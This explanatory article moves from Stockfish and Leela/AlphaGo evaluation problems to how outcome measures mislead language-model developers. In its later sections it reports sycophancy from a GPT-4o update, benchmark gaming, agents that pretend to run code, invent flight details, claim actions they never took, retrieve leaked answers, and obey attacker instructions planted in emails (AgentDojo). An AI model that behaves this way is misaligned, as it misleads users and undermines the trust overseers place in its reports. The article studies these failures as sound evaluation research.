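Stockfish solved 450 fewer mate problems in May than in September, a 13% drop, even though it got better at winning games over the same period. Midway through, the Stockfish team released version 18, which was clearly stronger than version 17.

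*Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, which Uski posted on a forum in September 2026, seemed to show a longer decline. Uski took the 600 longest problems in the suite, with mates in 16 moves or more, and gave each engine ten seconds per problem on six processor cores. Stockfish 11, from 2020, found 288 mates, Stockfish 18 found 268, and Stockfish 19 found 243. Another program, Huntsman, found 443, so ten seconds was enough to solve many of the problems that Stockfish missed.

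Uski was not surprised, because version 11 could examine nearly three times as many positions in ten seconds as version 19. It searched about 10 million per second and version 19 only 3.5 million, since its hand-written scoring rules run faster than a neural network. When all versions get the same number of positions, the newer ones do better overall. Version 11 found 2,552 mates in the older suite in 2021, and the development versions of the past year have all found more than 3,000 in the corrected one.

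Eelco de Groot, another forum member, doubted that version 11 would beat version 19 consistently, because results vary from run to run when an engine uses several cores. Uski's figures come from a single run, and Uski also considered version 19 the best mate finder among the top engines. The test is fair evidence that a user who gives the engine ten seconds gets fewer long mates from the newer version, but poor evidence that the newer search method is worse at finding mates.

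### The repairs of August 2026

Developers who want to restore an ability like this need the mate suite to test whether the repair works and non-regression matches to limit how much strength the engine can lose as a result.

The patch of 10 August 2026 changed the depth limit on futility pruning. In the formula given by Next Chess Move, the new limit is

13 + 6 / (1 + x³/50,000,000,000), rounded to a whole number,

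where *x* is the sum of the sizes of two scores, the position's own and the one it has to reach. In a balanced position *x* is small and the limit is 19. When the scores are extremely one-sided, the limit falls to 13, so the engine prunes less in the positions where mates are most likely. In undecided positions, where most points are won and lost, it prunes much as before. This probably explains why the patch did not cost measurable strength.

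The patch improved the engine's results on the main suite, but on a second suite of 280 problems the engine went from 150 mates to 141. The drop might only reflect which problems happen to be in that suite.

Two weeks later, Robert Nurnberg simplified and extended the patch. The new version, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026), sets a variable called seekMate that controls both the pruning and how far the engine extends promising lines. It passed the two non-regression matches, with 205 more wins than losses in the fast games and 125 more in the slow ones. The number of mates found rose from 3,202 to 3,700 on the main suite but fell from 165 to 128 on the second.

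That fall is too large to be due to chance. All the problems in the second suite are mates in 10 to 21 moves, so the patch may have improved results at other lengths while worsening them at these, though best mates rose on both suites, from 24 to 31 on the second. The developers merged the patch because of its results on the main suite. Goodhart's law applies to mate suites too, so a developer who selects patches for their effect on 6,554 known problems may get an engine that is good at those problems in particular. A second suite helps only if the developers are willing to reject a patch because of its results there.

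The maintainers also have to judge how much playing strength a mate is worth. They merged the patch of 1 November 2025 although it had failed its long test for a gain in strength. The patch addressed a fault that appeared when somebody stepped backwards through a mating sequence during analysis. A shallow search could overwrite the stored result of a deeper one, and the engine would lose a mate it had already found. Next Chess Move records 96 more losses than wins in 75,360 slow games, a drop of about 0.4 Elo, well within the margin of error, in exchange for the extra mates.

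Another patch, in May 2026, protected mates found in one round of the search from being lost in the next, especially when the user interrupted the engine. With the patch, the engine found only 14 more mates on the suite. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260517-1844* (2026), users could see a change only in the last line of output. The patch still had to pass a match of 108,224 games to show that it did no harm.

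### Lines that end in mate

An engine that reports a forced mate also prints the moves leading to it. In a game, it plays only the first of these moves, then searches again after the opponent's reply. The printed line can therefore be wrong from the second move on without affecting the game's result.

Such errors used to be common. In a sample run in the suite's documentation, Stockfish 16 could search only 10,000 positions per problem. It found 524 mates, and the script flagged 600 bad lines from 351 of the problems. A line counts as bad if it is too short or too long, allows a draw, contains an illegal move or doesn't end in checkmate.

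In June 2024, VandeVondele added a test for this to the automated checks on Stockfish's code. The engine analyses 2,000 positions, and a script checks that every mating line from a completed round of search has the announced length, ends in mate and contains no illegal or drawing moves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240615-1006* (2024) records the change. According to the Stockfish project, by version 17 the engine gave complete lines as soon as it announced a mate.

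Inspecting the engine's output this way doesn't require a strong chess player. A short script that implements the rules of chess can check whether a line is legal and ends in mate, no matter how deep the search that produced it. But one line doesn't show whether the defender had a better reply, so the check doesn't prove that the mate is forced.

The developers have extended the check several times. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1845* (2025), in September 2025 they added runs on four processor threads, which can give different results each time but may expose faults that single-threaded runs don't. In June 2026 they began checking analysis that shows several lines at once. The accompanying patch seemed to slow the engine by 0.09%, though the measurement was too imprecise to rule out no slowdown, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260609-1736* (2026).

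A further check, from March 2026, tests the command for finding a mate within a given number of moves. It uses only 61 problems, none longer than mate in 2. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026) reports that trial runs with 50 or 100 problems from a harder set sometimes hadn't finished after 30 minutes, perhaps because of a few mates in 3. Even one of the world's strongest engines could apparently spend half an hour searching for very short mates. The patch of 24 August cut the time for the 61 problems from 17 seconds to 2.

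### Elo or test positions

Engine developers disagree about how much such tests should count. In the forum thread *Why is Stockfish removing killer moves in move ordering ?* (2024), Martin Sedlak, who tests his patches by self-play, said he was sometimes willing to give up some Elo for accuracy. He keeps 12 positions that he wants his engine to solve within seconds, and he had recently accepted a change that made the engine weaker but fixed some tactical problems. He compared developers who care only about Elo to people who measure happiness by wealth.

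Chaly, whose ProbCut change the maintainers would revert a year later, wrote scornfully that developers who improve an engine on test suites never manage to show that it is better at anything else. He said that stronger engines do get better at the suites on average, even if a particular version temporarily gets worse. He added that anyone who wanted the best engine for analysis might as well watch the mate suite.

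The long-term figures support Chaly's view. Stockfish finds far more mates than it did ten years ago, although hardly any of its patches were written for that purpose. But the maintainers watched the mate suite and reversed the most damaging patches, so the rise doesn't show what would have happened if they had selected patches by match results alone. In that case, the two patches of 2021 would presumably have stayed in the code.

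Sedlak still judges patches by their results in games and uses the 12 test positions only to detect when something he cares about has broken. This avoids the main weakness of the old test suites, which developers used to rank engines and then tuned their engines to solve. But someone has to think of an ability before it can be tested. Twelve positions cover very little, and even 6,554 mate problems don't test whether the engine can defend a fortress, for example.

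### Won positions

The style in which an engine wins is harder to measure than the number of mates, and engines that learn only from results can develop a strange style. Leela Chess Zero became known for reaching a completely won position and then moving its pieces around for dozens of moves without making progress.

Leela plays this way because its network learned to estimate the result of the game, and in a completely won position many moves lead to the same result, whether or not they bring mate closer. If the estimate for each move is about 99%, tiny errors in the estimates decide which one the engine plays.

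Leela's developers responded by adding a network output, called the moves-left head, that estimates how many more moves the game will last. Lc0 v0.25 introduced support for it in May 2020 (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). The developers hoped that the search would use the estimate to choose shorter wins, and that using it in the training games would teach the network not to shuffle its pieces even when the estimate was switched off. They also thought it could help the engine budget its time.

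Aimless play becomes a defect when it turns wins into draws. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A tester in the forum thread *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela* reported that Leela often reached a totally won endgame against Fruit, a much older engine, and then drew under this rule. The report is weak evidence because the tester's main example was king and rook against king and rook, which is normally a draw anyway. According to another comment in the thread, endgames contribute less than 15% of an engine's Elo.

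Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, checked Leela's endgame play against tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. Leela chose a move in every non-trivial position with three or four pieces, and the researchers counted a mistake whenever the move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With a strong network and a short search of 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece positions and 714 in the roughly 20.6 million four-piece positions, or about one in 29,000.

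Haque and colleagues grouped queen-against-rook positions by how many moves away the mate was, and found that the network on its own made more mistakes in groups with fewer positions. This fits the idea that a network learns rare positions badly, as KataGo did with its rings of stones. But they did not count how often each kind of position came up in Leela's training games, so the explanation is not certain.

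Haque and colleagues treated a slow win as equal to a fast one. An engine could therefore make no mistakes by their measure and still never win, if each move kept the win available without bringing mate closer. They left for future work the question of how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule this way. Checking each move against perfect play, as they did, can miss a fault that is obvious to anyone who watches the whole game.

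### Half a point is enough

In Go, the player with more territory wins. AlphaGo was trained the same way, on wins and losses without regard to the margin, so when it was ahead, it often made small, safe moves that a professional would consider slack, and it won by less than it could have.

Go players explained this during the 2016 match by saying that AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by one point over an 80% chance of winning by ten. Irpan (2016) objected that even this explanation wrongly implied that the program considered the margin, when it compared only the probabilities of winning.

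In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), Bill Spight, a strong amateur, pointed out that a player who lets a lead shrink may later make an error larger than the remaining lead. Another member replied that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances already included that risk. Spight answered that the estimate was itself subject to error. He was right in principle, since AlphaGo had just lost the fourth game after badly overestimating its chances, but slack moves had not caused that loss.

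It can also be hard to tell which moves are slack. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let a group of its own stones die. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the game, Fan, Gu and Zhou call the choice foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best move. But AlphaGo's estimated winning chance barely changed. The dead stones then made a large move elsewhere possible, and ten moves later the estimate was above 70%. The commentators still thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game at once.

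AlphaGo's indifference to points was a weakness when it was behind. According to *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016), its play in the fourth game became dramatically worse as its chances of winning fell. It made threats that Lee could easily answer, which lost points or used up moves that might have been useful later. A human player who is slightly behind will usually keep the game close and wait for a mistake, but AlphaGo's evaluation treated a narrow loss the same as a heavy one.

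KataGo's training uses the winning margin as well as the result. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that each game's result gives the network only one noisy win-or-loss signal, although it depends on much more detailed information. He therefore also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point of the board at the end, which adds 361 ownership targets per game on a full-sized board.

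If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the network can't learn where it went wrong from the result alone, but it can from who ended up owning the points in that corner. In Wu's comparison runs, adding training targets such as ownership made learning noticeably more efficient, and still helped at the end, when the program played at about professional level.

KataGo also gives the score some weight when it chooses moves, which favors better moves even when the game is decided. This makes it more useful for reviewing endgames. Winning still has to count for more, since a program that maximized only points would risk a safe win for a bigger one. Weighting the score did not protect KataGo from the ring attacks, in which its estimates of the result were wrong.

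### Scores that analysts read

Match results are least useful for checking the evaluations an engine displays, because the engine only has to rank moves correctly to choose one. If a programmer added half a pawn to every score, the engine would play the same moves, but every evaluation on the user's screen would be wrong.

Leela's scores show how arbitrary the numbers can be. Its network predicts a result *q* between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, which the program converts to hundredths of a pawn and displays. In the release that introduced the moves-left head, the developers changed the conversion again, to 90 × tan(1.5637541897 × *q*). With this formula, a *q* of 0.5, which is an expected score of 75%, appears as an advantage of 89 hundredths of a pawn.

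Older versions of Stockfish had a setting called contempt that deliberately skewed its scores. It made the engine treat a draw as slightly worse than an even result so that it would keep playing for a win against weaker opponents. This could gain points in a tournament, but it made the evaluation of a position depend on which side the engine was playing. Somebody analysing a game wants the same evaluation from both sides.

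A later term, called optimism, drew the same complaint. *Regression analysis of the eval-result relationship*, a discussion on Stockfish's GitHub page, compares the score Stockfish gave at each of its moves in a Fishtest match, about 15.6 million scores in all, with the result of the game. It fits the curve that best predicts the result from the score, with the only constraint that a higher score can never predict a worse result.

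A score of +200, meaning two pawns ahead, predicted an average result of 0.80. A score of −200 predicted 0.13, which leaves 0.87 for the opponent. If the scores were symmetrical, the opponent's result would also be 0.80. When a user steps through a game, the engine evaluates the position for White and Black in turn, so its score jumps back and forth even if neither player has made a mistake.

The author at first blamed optimism, and a version without optimism and the other asymmetrical terms gave more balanced scores. But when a version without optimism played 100,000 games against itself, its scores were still lopsided, so optimism was not the only cause. In another 100,000 games between the versions with and without optimism, the scores from the version with optimism predicted the results more accurately.

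## Where have outcome scores misled developers of language models?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce advice, code and airline bookings. No rules settle how good this work is, as they settle who won a chess game, so developers have to decide what counts as success. They have used approval from users, votes between two answers, passed software tests and the final state of a database. Models have scored well on every one of these measures with work that looked much worse on closer inspection.

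### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the next day. It published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

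OpenAI refines its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favour answers that agree with the user.

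The update also changed the model's memory of users and its access to recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Stockfish's developers suspected a similar conflict between changes in 2019, when a rook table tuned on older code made the engine slightly weaker.

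Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and usage of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Staff also spent time talking to the model, a step known informally as a "vibe check". Some of these expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it.

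OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the good numbers or the few testers who were uneasy. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It spent the next two days monitoring how people used the model. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

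A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured immediate approval, which was much the same thing the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. A user who presses thumbs-up after a warm endorsement of a bad business plan doesn't yet know how the business will turn out. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

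A better outcome measure might well have caught the problem. Developers could, for example, present the model with a series of foolish plans and count how often it objects. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. But, as with chess engines, somebody has to think of the test first. The only warning that came from trying the new model was the testers' vague unease, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless.

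OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, compares models in pairs, somewhat like opponents in a chess match. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into a ranking that developers and journalists follow closely.

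The site first used Elo ratings and later changed to the Bradley-Terry model, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain. Each language model has a single strength β, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

This is the Elo curve on a different scale. Elo ratings change after every game, whereas the Bradley-Terry calculation finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes at once. It can compare two models that were never matched against each other, provided a chain of other opponents connects them. It assumes that strength is transitive and that the recorded votes are a fair sample.

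It also takes for granted that the better answer tends to win the vote. Voters turned out to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold type. In August 2024 the organisers introduced an adjusted ranking, called style control, which adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γx))).

Here *x* is the difference in length between the two answers, and γ is the effect of length that best fits the votes. Similar terms account for formatting. The adjusted strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted. With these adjustments, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

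Style control improved the outcome measure without anybody grading the answers. But it treats padding and useful detail alike. It also corrects only for features that the organisers thought to count, and flattery and confident errors are harder to count than length.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh and colleagues also examined how companies used the site, using data on about two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten in early 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

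As with Stockfish patches, repeated tries can succeed by luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The organisers, who now call the site Arena, correctly replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, which was about 21 points for each score. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that is allowed to choose between two scores benefits from such noise.

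The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. The organisers objected that these figures depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

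A rough calculation supports the organisers on the question of luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good models should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high, and ties would lower that figure a little. Votes cast after the release gradually remove this error. The organisers promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, they would label its score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. They also said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it.

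New votes cannot remove a real difference in how well the variants please the site's visitors. A company with 27 variants can find the one whose manner visitors like most, which may not be the most accurate or useful. The version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released for download. The organisers argue that it is good to help companies find their best models. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that their first reply did not address the selection of scores, a practice he thought encouraged companies to game the system.

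Companies can also train on the questions visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. The organisers pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that a language model grades the answers, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on the live site. It still suggests that a model can get much better at this type of question without getting much better in general, just as a patch to a chess engine can suit the opening book used to test it.

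Many gaps on leaderboards are too small to show which model is better, even without selection. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead could easily be due to chance. Fishtest would have required more results before either model was accepted as better.

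### Code that passes its tests

Software tests seem to give a firmer result than a vote, because a program either passes them or doesn't. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader tests it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared this kind of score with the judgement of people who would have to maintain the code.

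METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of 18 tasks that had taken the developers of two large projects an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks as an agent, meaning that it could use tools and work through many steps by itself. Its code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

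Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. So the agent had saved some work, but less than the test results suggested. METR also discovered that in several runs the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub, which hosts the projects. METR excluded those runs, which would have counted as successes on the tests alone.

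METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with people who maintain the projects. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 problems. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated ones. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem.

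The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human patches, which shows how much a verdict depends on the reviewer.

Better tests could catch many of these faults. A patch that breaks other code will fail if the tests cover that code, and a program can check formatting. It is much harder to test whether the next developer will understand the patch, though that may determine how much work the patch causes in later years.

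The automated grader was more reliable when it rejected a patch. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found that the grader had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. In the smaller study, all 11 patches that failed the tests had faults in their main function. But tests can also be too strict. OpenAI noted in a review of coding benchmarks that developers often write tests for one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail.

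Inspection can also improve the tests. When METR (2026) revised the tasks it uses to measure the length of task that AI agents can complete, it changed or removed those with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. It still scored agents by their results.

### Merged code as a measure

Developers could count merged patches instead of passed tests, since a merge means a person accepted the work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of AI agents' proposals to reorganise existing code. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, which checks for errors and poor style, though they often removed old warnings too.

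A merge doesn't prove that a change works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to make programs faster or less wasteful. Only one fix in nine included a test of the performance it was meant to improve. In most of the merged fixes that included tests, those tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had achieved anything. Developers could catch this by running each new test on the old code and ignoring it if it passes. Measuring the program's speed before and after the change would be better.

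Reviewers may also treat identical results differently depending on whether a human or an AI produced them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 86.2% of respondents said they would probably accept a routine clean-up by a human without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks, compared with 73.6% for a clean-up by an AI. The gap was wider for added tests, at 79.5% against 61.5%. This may reflect prejudice, or experience with tests like the ones in *Merged, Not Measured*. METR avoided the problem by hiding who had written each patch.

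### Right answers by the wrong route

A research agent may search the web, read documents and run calculations before answering. Most benchmarks for such agents check only the answer. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) added checklists of the steps an agent should take, with 99 questions for 15 tasks from GAIA, an established benchmark, and 34 for five new tasks. A language model read the full transcript of each run and answered yes or no to every question.

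One task asked how many points the Formula One drivers older than 28 had scored in a certain race. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer, 46, and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. It lost marks for adding up the points itself instead of running the calculation in code, as the checklist required. GPT-4.1 mini followed the procedure almost perfectly and scored 97, but it made a reasoning error and got the answer wrong. o3-mini also got the answer wrong and scored 25. It had skipped the race calendar, picked the wrong race and pretended to run code.

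The checklist shows a clear difference between the two models that failed, and a developer could use it to find out what to fix. It is less convincing as a judgement of GPT-4.1, which correctly added five small numbers. Gritta and colleagues made that step mandatory and gave it a high weight, and acknowledged that experts in another field might choose differently. The old chess test suites had the same weakness, since they marked down any good move the examiners hadn't listed.

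On the 15 GAIA tasks, o3-mini answered 40% correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 33%, a difference of one task. For compliance, o3-mini scored 44 and GPT-4.1 mini 70. With so few tasks, ranking the models by correct answers means very little, while the compliance gap is based on many more observations. Gritta and colleagues also found that some agents had retrieved leaked GAIA answers from the web, so they wrote new tasks. New tasks are a better outcome measure and remove that shortcut without anyone having to read transcripts.

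### Bookings that break the rules

Customer-service agents can do harm even when they complete the task. τ-bench, a popular benchmark, simulates customers of an airline and an online shop. It gives the agent a written policy and scores the agent mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed the transcripts of three models on τ-bench. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

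| Model and setting | Success by final state | Success with acceptable procedure | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop, Mistral's model beat Kimi when scored by final state but fell behind under the stricter count. Mistral's model often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. Kimi mostly misstated or broke the policy. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's consent and then never carried it out.

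GPT-5 judged all the transcripts, including its own. The researchers therefore read all 131 airline successes that it had rejected, and they agreed with about 94% to 95% of its verdicts, depending on the model. This check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The strict count also doesn't weight violations by seriousness, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does.

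Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in the benchmark. Some tasks left out legitimate solutions. In some runs, the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action. The agent then had no chance to carry out the action, and sometimes succeeded by accident.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for final-state scoring. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 95% to 99% of successful runs contained no violation. The final check catches most forbidden changes, because an agent that wrongly cancels a reservation leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task.

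The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Yu's rules cover changes to the database, while Cao and colleagues also counted false statements to the customer, which the database does not record. The models and benchmark versions also differ. A careful comparison of the final database may be nearly enough for a company that only wants to prevent unauthorised changes, but someone has to check the conversation to find out whether a customer was given false information about a refund.

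Yu found more hidden violations on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails and other documents contain instructions planted by an attacker. An agent can complete the user's task and also send money to the attacker. Of 570 successful runs, 71 included an action that Yu's policy checker would have blocked. In 26 of these, the user had asked for the action, so the checker was arguably too strict. AgentDojo also records whether the attacker succeeded, and this second outcome measure identifies the most serious cases without judging the agent's steps.

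### Counting only clean successes

Several benchmarks from 2026 build such conditions into the score. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gives agents 73 tasks that involve handling aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, and runs each task three times. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches every goal without breaking a safety rule at any point. An agent that shut down the wrong engine and then restarted it would fail, even if every switch ended up in the right position.

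Such a rule would be unfair if the tasks were impossible without a violation. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) checked whether they were. Eight models attempted 648 tasks up to four times each, and a run counted as clean if the agent completed the task without exceeding its authority. On average, 33.7% of runs were clean, and the rest included ordinary failures as well as violations. However, 86% of the tasks had at least one clean run. Agents succeeded only by breaking a rule on 35 tasks, about 5%, so the rules seldom prevented them from doing the work.

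Compliance is a poor score by itself, too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software, and 165 of its 555 tasks forbid certain actions or changes. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest rate of compliance with these prohibitions, 95.2%, but ranked 14th of 16 overall. An agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule, so a developer who chose models by compliance alone might pick one that rarely finishes a job.

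## Does checking each step work better than checking the final answer?

Developers can grade an agent's steps to train it as well as to rank it. Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, whatever steps led there, while process supervision trains it on judgements of the steps. In 2023 process supervision looked more accurate, at least for mathematics. In 2025 a well-known reasoning model learned from final answers without anyone judging its steps, and the case for process supervision now rests more on safety than on accuracy.

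### The argument for supervising steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. One of their examples is a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. A process-based assistant would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest. A person can check each of these steps without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves.

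Checking each step matters most where outcomes arrive late or never. Nobody can test a government policy thousands of times, as Fishtest tests a patch, or wait decades to train on the results of a forecast. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that AI trained on outcomes would improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and lag at long-range planning. People trust some things they have never seen work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for putting them together.

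Their other argument is about systems that game the measure. Most outcome measures cannot fully distinguish good results from results that only look good. It may be easier for a sufficiently capable system to raise its score by tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the job. If people instead reward each step based on whether it makes sense to them beforehand, the system gets no extra reward when the tampering works.

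Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on one final score had replaced systems built from separate, understandable parts. They hoped that one part of a process-based system could protect the system by rejecting any change that made another part's role unclear. A commenter on the forum copy of Ought's essay asked why the people running such a system would want this rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise the final result. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive because they are cheap, since many kinds of robot could share one vision network.

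Others doubted that people know good procedures for most tasks, and worried that a fixed procedure would limit a model's creativity. One commenter argued that it may be easier to predict how a system optimised for a known outcome will fail than to find the faults in thousands of lines of human-written code. On that view, people should spend their limited time on specifying outcomes better.

Chess engines are good evidence for that last objection, because the rules define the outcome exactly and counting results works. The objection is weaker for a thirty-year forecast, because a better definition of success does not make the result arrive sooner.

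### Two kinds of reward model

Suppose a customer buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. A model works out the change as follows:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 dollars.
2. The change is 20 − 14 = 8 dollars.

Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the final answer of 8 dollars is right. A program that compares only the final answer with the answer key will mark the solution correct.

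Developers often train a second language model, called a reward model, to score the first model's solutions. For an outcome reward model, they collect many solutions, check the final answers, and train the reward model to predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer. In a common version, every step gets the label of the whole solution, so both lines about the pens would count as correct. For a process reward model, people read each solution and mark the first mistake. The steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect, so both lines about the pens would count as incorrect.

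A trained reward model can score solutions to new problems without an answer key. The developer can have the first model write a hundred solutions and keep the one with the best score, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the developer has to combine these into one score. If the three steps of a solution get 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the product of these probabilities, about 0.68, estimates the chance that the whole solution is correct.

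### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the methods on primary-school problems. They trained one version of their model on its own solutions, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. They trained another to imitate complete solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision because the training covered every step. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers took either the most common answer or the one a reward model rated highest. Annotators then looked for reasoning errors in a sample of correctly answered problems.

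| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
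| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

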